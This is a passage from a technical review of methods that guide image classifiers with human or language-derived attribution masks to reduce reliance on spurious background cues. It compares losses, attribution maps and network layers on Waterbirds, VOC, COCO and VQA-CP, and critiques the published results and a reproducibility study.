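There are two more reasons to doubt the Waterbirds rows. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.7% average and 55.0% worst-group accuracy for GALS on the 100% variant, very close to the original results. The PARIC figures for that variant are also inconsistent. For the average accuracies to match the class accuracies, waterbirds would have to make up 14% of the test set in the GALS column, 19% in the next and 7% in the last.

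Liu and colleagues got much better results from CLIP's maps by changing how the classifier uses them. Their method, SupER, divides an image's features into two sets and trains a classifier on each. Guidance pushes the first classifier's map towards CLIP's map for a single word, such as "bird", and the second's towards everything else. After training, SupER discards the second set. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its last column shows results for an ordinary network trained and tested on birds with the background removed.

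| Dataset | Unguided | GALS | SupER | No background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95% | 64.9% | 75.4% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds-100% | 46.4% | 55.0% | 79.7% | 83.0% |

SupER comes within about three points of removing the background, even when no training image breaks the correlation. On MetaShift, a dataset whose test images include combinations absent from training, SupER's worst-group accuracy averaged 76.8% over four subsets. GALS averaged 66.0%, slightly below the unguided network's 67.3%, so its success on Waterbirds doesn't carry over to every dataset.

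The choice of word also mattered. On dog pictures, replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered SupER's worst-group score by 4.8 points. Averaging the maps from two or five phrases instead of using one lowered it by about 2.5 points, possibly because each phrase added its own errors. This gives reason to doubt that averaging more maps generally helps.

### Maps from a segmentation system

Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, use WeCLIP+, a segmentation system that combines CLIP with another pretrained image model. The user lists words for the object and for the background, and WeCLIP+ produces a map of the object. The guidance loss scales this map, M, and the classifier's own map, S, so that each adds up to 1, and then compares them:

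L_guide = Σ S · log(S / M), summed over all positions

Suppose M puts 0.9 of its weight on the digit in an image and 0.1 on a grey corner patch. A classifier whose map puts 0.2 on the digit and 0.8 on the patch has a loss of 1.36, and one whose map matches M has a loss of zero. The loss depends only on these shares, so the classifier can't lower it by weakening its map everywhere, as it can with the gradient penalties in GALS and its predecessors.

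Training uses only the guidance loss for the first 11 or 13 of 30 passes through the data. It then adds the classification loss, and λ keeps rising so that guidance stays important.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST and on ColoredMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are reversed in testing. Concept distillation, one of the baselines, uses sample images of a concept instead of masks. The table shows test accuracy.

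| Method | ColoredMNIST | Decoy MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.1% | 52.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 31.0% | 97.2% |
| Concept distillation | 50.9% | 98.9% |
| *Learning to Look* | 64.9% | 96.2% |

The comparison is probably not like for like, because the baseline results appear to be copied from earlier papers. Only the new method has a reported spread between runs, and the 31.0% is exactly the figure that Rieger and colleagues published.

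On Decoy MNIST, the text-derived maps did nearly as well as exact masks. However, the background words for this dataset included "corner", "patch" and "corner patch". Whoever gave these words to WeCLIP+ already knew about the shortcut and could just as easily have masked the corners with a few lines of code. GALS requires less prior knowledge, since a user can prompt it with the word "bird" without suspecting that lakes are a shortcut.

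The ColoredMNIST result is more surprising, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a map of the whole digit can't guide a model towards one over the other. Yang and colleagues reduced each map to a thin band along the digit's outline. The guidance towards shape therefore came from this processing step rather than the word "digit". They report no run without the step, so it's unclear how much the language contributed.

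They also chose λ in a new way, by maximising validation accuracy × (1 − guidance loss). This is a sensible response to the tuning problem in GALS, since accuracy alone can favour weak guidance. But when the guidance loss is above 1, a less accurate model scores higher than a more accurate one at the same loss. For example, at a loss of 1.5, a model with 90% accuracy scores −0.45 and one with 50% accuracy scores −0.25. This did no harm here because the selected settings had positive scores.

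### Guidance without a map

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, drop the map and use a frozen language model that learned only from text. In the explicit form of their method, a person describes each class in words and the language model turns each description into a list of numbers, e. Training then makes the similarities between images resemble the similarities between the descriptions of their classes:

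L_guide = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ (sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) − sim(eᵢ, eⱼ))²

Here N is the number of images in a batch, zᵢ is the classifier's features for image i, and eᵢ is the description of its class. The language model isn't needed after training.

The implicit form passes the image's features through the frozen language model on their way to the final classifier, with a trainable layer on each side to convert the format. It uses no descriptions or guidance loss. Gowda and colleagues suggest that the language model acts as an attention filter. But a transformer's attention only divides weight among tokens, and the language model receives the entire image as one token, so it can't favor the bird over the lake. It applies a fixed transformation to the features, and the image network adapts to that transformation during training.

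Neither form specifies which part of an image the classifier should use. In the explicit form, the target similarity of two images depends only on their labels. If every waterbird appears on water, features that encode only the background can match the targets perfectly. The loss can still help if some images break the correlation or if it changes which features are easiest to learn, but it doesn't provide the location information that a mask does.

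The three shortcut datasets were:

- **Tinted-CIFAR10**, small photographs in ten classes, each with its own colour tint in training. The test images have no tint or a different one.
- **Skewed-CelebA**, faces to classify as male or female. In training, blond hair goes with women and other hair colours with men.
- **Waterbirds**.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with only the groups that contradict the shortcut for the last two datasets.

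| Test images | Unguided | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted-CIFAR10 | 16.5 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| Blond men | 56.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Women who are not blond | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

The gains on faces are large. On Tinted-CIFAR10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy, neither form helps much. On Waterbirds, the better form still misclassifies four out of five waterbirds on land, and the unguided baseline scores near the bottom of the known range for this dataset. Gowda and colleagues compared their method only with unguided training, not with GALS or reweighting, so these results can't show that dropping the map is a good idea.

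To their credit, they tested whether the language itself matters. The next table shows overall accuracy on Skewed-CelebA, where the unguided network scored 61.3%.

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explicit, correct descriptions | 72.1% |
| Explicit, class names only | 70.0% |
| Explicit, mismatched descriptions | 68.9% |
| Explicit, language model with random weights | 67.3% |
| Implicit, pretrained language model | 75.9% |
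| Implicit, the same weights in shuffled order | 70.9% |
| Implicit, language model with random weights | 57.4% |

Gowda and colleagues conclude that the explicit form's gains come from the meaning of the descriptions. That is plausible for ordinary CIFAR-10, because mismatched descriptions lowered accuracy there. On the face dataset, about 70% of the gain remained with the wrong descriptions. This dataset has only two classes, so swapping their descriptions leaves every similarity in the loss unchanged. Unless the descriptions were mismatched in some other way, even the remaining three points can't be due to meaning. The implicit form kept about two thirds of its gain with shuffled weights, though the other five points may well reflect something the language model had learned.

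### Current segmentation and chat models

Newer models can produce much better masks than CLIP. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for the distinguishing features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak. They then used Grounded-SAM, which outlines whatever a phrase names, to make masks of these features in 1,500 training images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning on these masks raised the accuracy of an image transformer from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard models get wrong. On ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 42.3%. Classes with no masks in the fine-tuning data gained about as much on ImageNet-A as classes with masks.

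With masks of the whole object instead of its parts, the scores were 24.1% and 41.7%. Elisha and colleagues take this as evidence that parts are the better guide, but the evidence is thin, because the part-based method itself scored 24.1% on ImageNet-A in another of their experiments. Their side experiment with Grounded-SAM may matter more. Prompted with only the class name, Grounded-SAM produced masks that worked practically as well as the ground-truth object masks, so for common objects a text prompt can apparently replace hand-drawn outlines.

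A chat model can also replace the person who judges explanations. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a short description of each class. Software divides the classifier's attribution map into regions, and GPT-4o labels each one as relevant or irrelevant. The irrelevant regions become the mask for the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

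Koebler and colleagues applied this to knee X-rays with planted hospital tags that revealed the diagnosis. They had GPT-4o check the images on which the classifier was most confident, and 56% of these contained a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and 2% of those on which it was least confident. Interactive methods that select uncertain examples would have missed nearly all of the tagged images.

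| Judge | Rejected regions that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 points |

GPT-5's judgements were already perfect by this measure, so better chat models probably won't help much on this task. Subsampling the training data to balance the groups raised worst-group accuracy more than GPT-4o's masks did, but it lowered overall accuracy and required someone to label which images had tags.

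### What the user supplies, and which errors come with it

| Method | What the user supplies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PARIC | A phrase for the object | CLIP makes the same mistake in most of the 50 maps |
| SupER | One word for the object | The word is too general, or CLIP's map is wrong too often to override |
| *Learning to Look* | Words for the object and the background | The background words omit a shortcut that nobody suspects |
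| Explicit language guidance | A description of each class | The descriptions fit the shortcut as well as the object |
| Implicit language guidance | Nothing | The user has no way to specify what counts |
| Concept-guided fine-tuning | Class names | The language model lists the shortcut as a feature of the class |
| Chat model as judge | A description of each class | The judge accepts a shortcut or rejects real evidence |

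Concept-guided fine-tuning can reinforce the shortcut it is meant to prevent. Elisha and colleagues give water as an example of legitimate evidence for a duck. This is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but on Waterbirds a mask that included water would teach the model to classify birds by their background. A mask based on the single word "bird" avoids this.

Even an accurate outline may not be the best guide. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found that when everything outside the mask was blurred, classifiers were more accurate with masks learned for the task than with masks from Segment Anything, a general segmentation model.

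In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how CLIP's errors affect a guided classifier. They trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers, using either CLIP's maps or true outlines as the target. For a ResNet trained on pets, the classifier's map overlapped the animal by 2.5% with CLIP's maps and by 67.1% with outlines. In 12 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, guidance from CLIP produced less overlap than no guidance. The networks guided by outlines were more accurate in only half of the combinations. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so a classifier could have kept using a shortcut without losing accuracy.

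## Which loss, attribution method and layer guide a model best?

GALS, CRAYON and R4 use different losses, attribution maps, networks and data, so their published results don't show which of these choices matters. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, by Sukrut Rao, Moritz Böhle and colleagues, compares the main choices under the same conditions, using ordinary photographs with boxes around the objects as rationales.

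The photographs come from two standard collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 (20 kinds of object, about 2,500 training images) and MS COCO 2014 (80 kinds, about 74,000 training images). A photograph often has several labels, and the network scores each label separately. The photographs contain shortcuts that nobody planted. For example, an unguided network treated a person in the picture as evidence for a bicycle. Computing a map for every label would have slowed training considerably, so Rao and colleagues guided the network on only one randomly chosen correct label per image at each step.

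### Four losses on four pixels

Each loss compares an attribution map A with a mask M, which is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. A⁺ is A with its negative values set to zero. Â and Â⁺ are A and A⁺, each divided by its largest absolute value.

Energy: −(Σ M·A⁺) / (Σ A⁺)

L1: average over all pixels of |M − Â⁺|

Per-pixel cross-entropy: −(average over the pixels in the box of log Â⁺)

RRR*: Σ (1 − M)·Â²

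The paper proposes the Energy loss, which is the negative of the Energy score. That score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, and researchers had previously used it only to evaluate maps. RRR* extends the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to any attribution map. Unlike the original, it divides the map by its peak, so a network can't lower the loss by shrinking all its attributions equally.

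Suppose an image has four pixels and the first two are inside the box. Higher is better for the Energy score, and lower is better for the other three.

| Attribution map | Energy score | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1, 0) | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.0625 |
| (4, 1, 0, 0), nothing outside the box | 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (4, 4, 1, 0), box filled evenly | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.0625 |
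| (4, 4, 4, 4), everything highlighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the attribution outside the box improves every value except the cross-entropy, which is computed only from pixels inside the box. A map that highlights the whole image gets the best possible cross-entropy, so this loss does not directly discourage a network from using the background.

L1 gives the third map a lower loss than the second, even though the third has some attribution outside the box, because L1 also rewards filling the box. Boxes usually contain some background, so rewarding this can push a network to treat the corners around a bird as evidence. Energy and RRR* give the second map the lower loss. Neither specifies how attribution should be distributed within the box, so the network can rely on the beak alone.

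The two usual measures of localisation, the Energy score and overlap, conflict in the same way. If the highlight includes every pixel with at least half the peak value, the second map has an overlap of 0.5 and the third has a perfect overlap of 1.

### Networks that are easier to explain

Rao and colleagues tested three types of ResNet50. For the ordinary type, they used input times gradient and Grad-CAM.

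The second type, called an X-DNN, needs only one backward pass to compute integrated gradients, which normally require many gradient calculations between a blank image and the real one. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) uses networks in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number, such as ReLU networks without added constants. Their gradient is the same all along the line from a black image to the real one, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the real image. The constants in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) made the plain gradient miss a cue that integrated gradients detected.

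The third type, the B-cos network, changes the basic calculation inside the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit, as Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) define it in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, also reduces its output when the inputs and weights point in different directions:

output = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

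Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and B is a setting. Suppose B = 2 and the input is x = (3, 4), which has length 5. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input and give the maximum output, 5. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns the network needs to detect.

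For any image, a whole B-cos network reduces to one weight per input value. Multiplying each weight by its input value gives a contribution map that adds up exactly to the class score. Böhle and colleagues report that these networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones, with the best exceeding 80% on ImageNet. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converted existing networks, including CLIP, into B-cos networks using a fraction of the usual training compute.

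Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still miss an input's influence, because the weights also change with the image. In the example with weights (1, 0), the contributions are 1.8 and 0, but changing the second input from 4 to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3. A guidance loss on this map would not penalise the unit for responding to the second input.

### Comparing models on several measures

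Rao and colleagues trained every combination of loss, map and layer with three values of λ, and measured F1, Energy score and overlap on validation images after each pass through the data. A guided network may have a better map but lower accuracy, and users will differ on how much accuracy they would give up. Rao and colleagues therefore kept every model that no other model from the same combination matched or beat on all the measures. These models form the *Pareto front*.

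For example, suppose three models have F1 and Energy scores of (80, 50), (79, 70) and (78, 65). The third is worse than the second on both measures, so we discard it. We keep the first two because neither beats the other on both. If one loss's front lies above another's throughout, the first loss is the better choice however the user weighs F1 against Energy score.

### Better maps, usually at some cost in accuracy

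The Energy loss gave the best combinations of Energy score and F1 for all three types of network on both datasets. L1 gave the best overlap, with few exceptions. Both results are expected, because the Energy loss optimises the Energy score directly and L1 rewards filling the box.

A less circular test used the object outlines available for some VOC test images. A larger share of the attribution inside the box fell on the object itself after training with Energy than with L1. Training with Energy did not use these outlines, so this is better evidence that the loss leads to more precise maps.

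The table gives the best Energy scores on VOC when guidance applied to the map at the input.

| Network | Map | Energy score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | Input times gradient | 55.8% | 69.0% |
| X-DNN | Integrated gradients | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| B-cos | Its own contributions | 71.7% | 79.4% |

B-cos clearly leads on both measures. But each row uses a different attribution method, so a higher Energy score might mean that the network relies less on the background or only that its map is less noisy. *CBM-Bench* (2026) ranked six networks by Energy score under three attribution methods, on three datasets. The networks first predict human-named concepts, such as a wing colour, and then derive the class from them. The rankings from Grad-CAM and input times gradient correlated at 0.54 on one dataset, −0.03 on another and −0.37 on the third. Six networks are too few for precise correlations,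 but the choice of map can evidently change which network appears to localise best.

Guidance sometimes improved accuracy as well. One X-DNN gained 7.2 points in Energy score and 1.4 in F1. More often, F1 fell as localisation improved. Rao and colleagues note that the test photographs resemble the training ones, so background cues still help, and guidance stops the network from using some of them. A small drop in F1 on such a test is therefore weak evidence against guidance.

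A similar loss had a large effect on attribution maps for chest X-rays. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) used 15,000 radiographs on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. For each abnormality in an image, the loss is the share of its Grad-CAM attribution that falls outside that abnormality's boxes, counting only values of at least half the peak. The first map in the four-pixel example would have a loss of zero, because its attribution outside the box is too weak to count. The table shows the Energy score, computed before this cut-off is applied, and F1 pooled over all abnormalities.

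| Network | Energy score, unguided | Weakest guidance | Strongest guidance | F1, unguided | F1, strongest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The first network is convolutional and the others are transformers. Most of the improvement in the maps came at λ = 0.1, the smallest weight tried, so there may be little reason to use a much larger one. F1 changed by less than four points in every case. Faruqui and Dubey trained each network once per setting, so some of those changes could be due to chance. They say that better agreement with the boxes doesn't establish that the maps are faithful.

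Using Grad-CAM also requires choosing which value to take the gradient of. In an earlier study, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 models on chest X-rays to compare seven options, some using the network's raw class scores and others its probabilities. Accuracy was similar across the options, but they report that raw scores gave more faithful and stable maps.

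Mathematically, the difference should be smaller. With two classes, the gradient of the difference in probabilities equals the gradient of the difference in raw scores times a positive number. Their method then rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, which cancels that number. The same network should therefore produce the same map with either option. Any difference must come from numerical error, which is most likely when the network is almost certain, or from chance differences between training runs.

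### Which layer to guide

A map can score the pixels of the image or the features at a later layer. For a later layer, Rao and colleagues treated its output as the input, computed the map there and enlarged it to the size of the image. They guided networks at the input, three intermediate layers and the final convolutional layer.

Guiding the final layer improved both localisation measures for every type of network. Guiding the input worked well for B-cos but barely improved the overlap for the other two types, probably because their input maps are so noisy.

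At the final layer, the choice of attribution method hardly mattered. ResNet50 averages each final feature over all positions before it computes the class scores, so a feature's gradient is the same at every position. Grad-CAM's averaging leaves that gradient unchanged, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as input times gradient, except that it sets negative values to zero.

Maps at the final layer are coarse, and detailed input maps are slow to guide because training has to differentiate a backward pass through the whole network. Guiding at an intermediate layer is a compromise. For B-cos, guiding at the second of the three intermediate layers improved the input map about as much as guiding at the input, and training ran 1.7 times as fast. Training ran up to twice as fast with guidance at the third.

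### Few boxes and coarse boxes

Drawing boxes for every image is slow, so Rao and colleagues tried training with boxes on only some images, increasing λ so that those few would still have enough influence. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), the Energy score of a B-cos network rose by up to 23.0 points, while F1 fell by 0.3. With boxes on 10%, the results were about as good as with all the boxes. The L1 loss needed more boxes to be useful, because with 1% it raised overlap by at most 1.4 points and lowered F1 by 2.5.

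They also enlarged the boxes by 10, 25 and 50% during training, then evaluated the maps against the original boxes. The Energy loss gave nearly the same results at every size, while the L1 loss did much worse with enlarged boxes.

The four-pixel example suggests why. If the box grows to include the third pixel, the map (4, 1, 0, 0) still has a perfect Energy score of 1, but its L1 loss rises from 0.19 to 0.44 because the third pixel should now be highlighted too. With Energy, an oversized box lets the network use some background but doesn't require it to.

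This agrees with Ghitu and colleagues' finding that enlarging masks does more damage than shrinking them. Their masks cover the *irrelevant* region, so a larger object box corresponds to a smaller mask.

A loose box is risky when a shortcut, such as a hospital tag or a patch of water, is right next to the object, because the network can keep using a shortcut that falls inside the box. The experiment with enlarged boxes measured localisation on ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show how much a network would still rely on such a shortcut.

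### Waterbirds with 48 boxes

The Waterbirds-100% experiment, with boxes for 1% of the training images, measures shortcut use more directly. Rao and colleagues removed every image that breaks the correlation from the validation set, so they could not use such images to choose a model. Their results are therefore better evidence than those for GALS of how well guidance works when all the available images contain the shortcut.

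The table shows accuracy in per cent with the Energy loss. The first two columns are the groups missing from training.

| Network and guided layer | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unguided | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary, input | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary, final layer | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |
| X-DNN, unguided | 39.8 | 38.6 | 69.1 |
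| X-DNN, input | 47.0 | 49.2 | 73.1 |
| X-DNN, final layer | 42.5 | 54.2 | 71.9 |
| B-cos, unguided | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, input | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| B-cos, final layer | 41.0 | 53.1 | 71.1 |

The paper reports that guiding B-cos at the input raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%, but these figures are for waterbirds on land. B-cos did worse on landbirds on water, where accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy therefore rose by about 3 points instead of 13.

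The ordinary network guided at its final layer did much better. Its accuracy on the weaker group rose from 39.6% to 56.1%, and it got about 420 more of the 5,794 test images right. The L1 loss did about as well there, with 57.1% and 55.4% on the two groups. These scores varied by 2.5 to 7 points between runs, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two losses is better against this shortcut.

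A B-cos network guided at the input had the best maps on VOC, but an ordinary network guided at the final layer made the best use of the boxes on Waterbirds. Although the datasets differ, this is a good reason not to choose a method by its Energy score when the aim is to remove a shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise found that losses aligning a map with a mask had weak and inconsistent effects on what the network relied on.

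Guiding the ordinary network at the input worked poorly. Accuracy on waterbirds on land fell by almost 6 points. When the task was to classify the background and guidance pointed outside the boxes, accuracy on landbirds on water fell from 60.4% to 50.7%. GALS did benefit from penalising input gradients, but it had a map for every training image and a balanced validation set.

### The map for the wrong class

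All these losses guide only the map for the *correct* class, so the network can still use the background to compute the score for the other class. Suppose it computes separate scores for waterbirds and landbirds, and lowers the waterbird score whenever it detects land. In Waterbirds-100%, no training image of a waterbird shows land, so this never shows up in the waterbird maps that the loss guides. Landbird images do show land, but on those the loss guides only the landbird map. The network could therefore have perfect guided maps throughout training and still misclassify a waterbird on land.

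Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, tested three ways of guiding both the correct-class map and the wrong-class map in two-class tasks. The first matches the difference between the two maps to the human rationale. This makes sense because the decision depends on the difference between the class scores. The second matches the wrong-class map to the inverse of the rationale, and the third matches it to the inverse of the correct-class map. The table gives the AUC, averaged over ten runs.

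| Guidance | Chest X-rays | Fake irises | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-class map only | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference between the maps | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Both maps matched to the rationale | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Wrong-class map opposed to the correct one | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

The first two methods helped noticeably on the faces. Removing a shortcut should matter there, because the test images came from different collections than the training images and mostly from different image generators. On fake irises, the spread of about 0.09 is much larger than any gain. On chest X-rays, whose test images resembled the training ones, all three did slightly worse than ordinary guidance. Guiding both maps is worth trying when the deployment data will differ from the training data, but these results don't justify using it by default.

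### A partial reproduction

Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) repeated part of Rao and colleagues' work in a paper with the same title and the subtitle *A Reproducibility Study*. By their count, the original involved 18 unguided and 480 guided training configurations. They had the resources to run only 3 unguided and 18 guided configurations, once each and only on COCO. They describe their results as indicative rather than conclusive.

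Most of the findings that could be tested held up. The Energy loss again gave the best Energy scores and the most precise maps within the boxes, and B-cos again had the best maps at the input. Training with a small share of the boxes still improved localisation. Enlarging the boxes by 50% did little harm with the Energy loss, but with the L1 loss, enlarging them by 25% made the network worse than the unguided one on both localisation and F1.

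Two of the original findings held only partly. Guiding the final layer helped with Energy and L1 but not with RRR*, which either worsened both measures or improved the map but lowered F1. The networks that gained in both localisation and accuracy were mostly B-cos, whereas in the original they were the other two types.

Sauter and colleagues couldn't check the claim that L1 gives the best overlap, because the published code lacked the thresholds and the validation images used to choose them. Their training with cross-entropy failed with invalid numbers, possibly because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single pixel inside the box with no positive attribution would break the loss. They didn't test the claim that guiding intermediate layers makes training faster.

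The code for Waterbirds was also missing, so they rewrote it from the paper's description. The table compares the B-cos results for waterbirds on land, in per cent.

| Training | Birds, original | Birds, repeated | Backgrounds, original | Backgrounds, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 43.4 | 40.5 | 56.6 | 59.5 |
| Energy | 56.1 | 55.0 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| L1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 57.2 |

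The results agree closely, especially for code written independently. The exception is L1 on backgrounds, which went from slightly better than the unguided network to slightly worse. The original gain was only 2.2 points, with a spread of 5 points between runs, so it may have been due to chance.

### Does a large box make a map look better?

A uniform map has an Energy score equal to the share of the image that the box covers. The score is 0.8 for a close-up that fills 80% of the image and 0.05 for a small bird that fills 5%, although the map contains no information in either case. On COCO, Sauter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between box size and Energy score. Part of this correlation could arise because large objects are easier to localise, but comparing Energy scores between datasets with different object sizes is still unsafe.

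They divided each score by the square root of the number of pixels in the box, which lowered the correlation to 0.17. But with this correction, even a perfect map scores lower on larger boxes. A box that covers a quarter of a 224 by 224 pixel image contains 12,544 pixels, so a perfect map scores 1/112 for it, compared with 1/20 for a box of 20 by 20 pixels. Subtracting the score of a uniform map might be a better correction, because it would show how much the network's map adds.

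They also built the correction into a new loss, called Energy*:

Energy* = 1 − Energy score / √(box area)

On VOC, this loss gave a higher F1 but a lower Energy score than the original. Within a single image, the box area is fixed, so the correction doesn't change which map is best and only weakens the guidance, more so for larger boxes. For the box that covers a quarter of the image, guidance becomes 112 times weaker at the same λ. The listed settings use λ = 0.5 for both losses, so Energy* may have done better on F1 only because it guided the network less. Comparing the losses over a range of λ values would test this.

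Another weakness of the Energy score is that it counts background inside the box as correct. Rao and colleagues' test with object outlines avoids this but ignores everything outside the box. Sauter and colleagues propose dividing the attribution on the object by *all* the positive attribution in the image. If only the first pixel of the map (4, 1, 1, 0) belongs to the object, the three scores are:

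- Energy score: 5/6, or 0.83
- Share of the attribution inside the box that is on the object: 4/5, or 0.80
- Share of all attribution that is on the object: 4/6, or 0.67

The third score is the product of the other two, so it is high only when both are. On 100 COCO images, the best B-cos network averaged 0.35, 0.33 and 0.16. Even after guidance, only about a sixth of its positive attribution was on the object. Some of the rest may be useful context, but the network has not learned to rely on the object alone.

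Guidance works with only a few annotations, but even then exact outlines may not be worth the extra work. Sauter and colleagues trained B-cos on VOC with either outlines or boxes for 8% of the images, about 200 photographs, and the boxes gave better results. They suggest that the strip of background inside a box contains helpful context, which fits their survey finding that people, too, sometimes need context to recognise an object. Each condition was run only once, so the ranking could easily change, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer outlines when training with the Energy loss on ordinary photographs.

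## In visual question answering, do human rationales beat random ones?

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph, such as "What colour are the bananas?" It can take a shortcut and answer from the question alone. Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so "yellow" is usually right even if the model ignores the photograph. Guidance is meant to counter this by marking the objects a person would need to see to answer. Two such methods raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on a test designed to expose the shortcut, but a later experiment got the same gains from meaningless marks.

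### A test in which the usual answers are wrong

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, measured how well a network can answer visual questions without the image. On VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, a network given only the question scored 43.0%, while a similar network also given the image scored 51.6%.

They then rearranged the collection into a harder test called VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped questions by their first few words and their correct answer, and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Always giving the most common training answer for the type of question scored 32.1% on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP. The best existing model they tried fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

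This design has a side effect on yes-or-no questions. If some test questions of a given type have the answer "yes", no training questions of that type do. A model that reversed the training answer would therefore be right almost every time, and one that guessed at random would be right about half the time. The network in the experiments below scored only 41% on these questions, so a method could improve the score a lot just by making the network rely less on what it had learned.

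### Ranking regions by human importance

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used rationales from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened the parts they needed to answer the question. These maps covered about 6% of the data. The network first detects objects and represents each one as a list of numbers. HINT gives each object's box a human importance score:

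score = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

E_in is the map's average value inside the box, and E_out is its average value outside. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The network's own importance score for an object is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that represent the object.

Human and network importance scores have different scales, so HINT compares only their rankings. Suppose people rank the bananas above the market stall, but the network's scores are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stall. The network's order is wrong, so HINT adds the difference, 0.3, to the guidance loss.

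HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, and on VQA v2 from 62.9% to 63.4%. Applying the same ranking loss to the network's internal weights, which set how much each object contributes, had no effect (39.4% on VQA-CP). Selvaraju and colleagues point out that later layers can make little use of the objects with high weights. When they hid objects one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the weights.

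Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that the right object can also support a wrong answer. Asked what a man was eating, their network said "hot dog", the more common answer in training, while relying on the banana in his hand. Their method, SCR, first makes the correct answer depend more on one of the marked objects than on any unmarked object. It then adds a second loss:

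L_crit = Σ over wrong answers a of w(a) · [S(a, v*) − S(correct, v*)]

Here v* is the marked object that most influences the correct answer, and S is an answer's sensitivity to it. The sum covers up to five wrong answers that the network ranks above the correct one. The weight w(a) is small for near-synonyms of the correct answer, so the loss hardly penalises "cattle" when the answer is "cow".

SCR raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.2% with the human maps and to 49.5% with objects named in people's written explanations. It reached 48.5% using only objects named in the question and answer, which requires no extra annotation. Human rationales therefore accounted for at most one point of the 9.8-point gain.

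### Irrelevant and random regions

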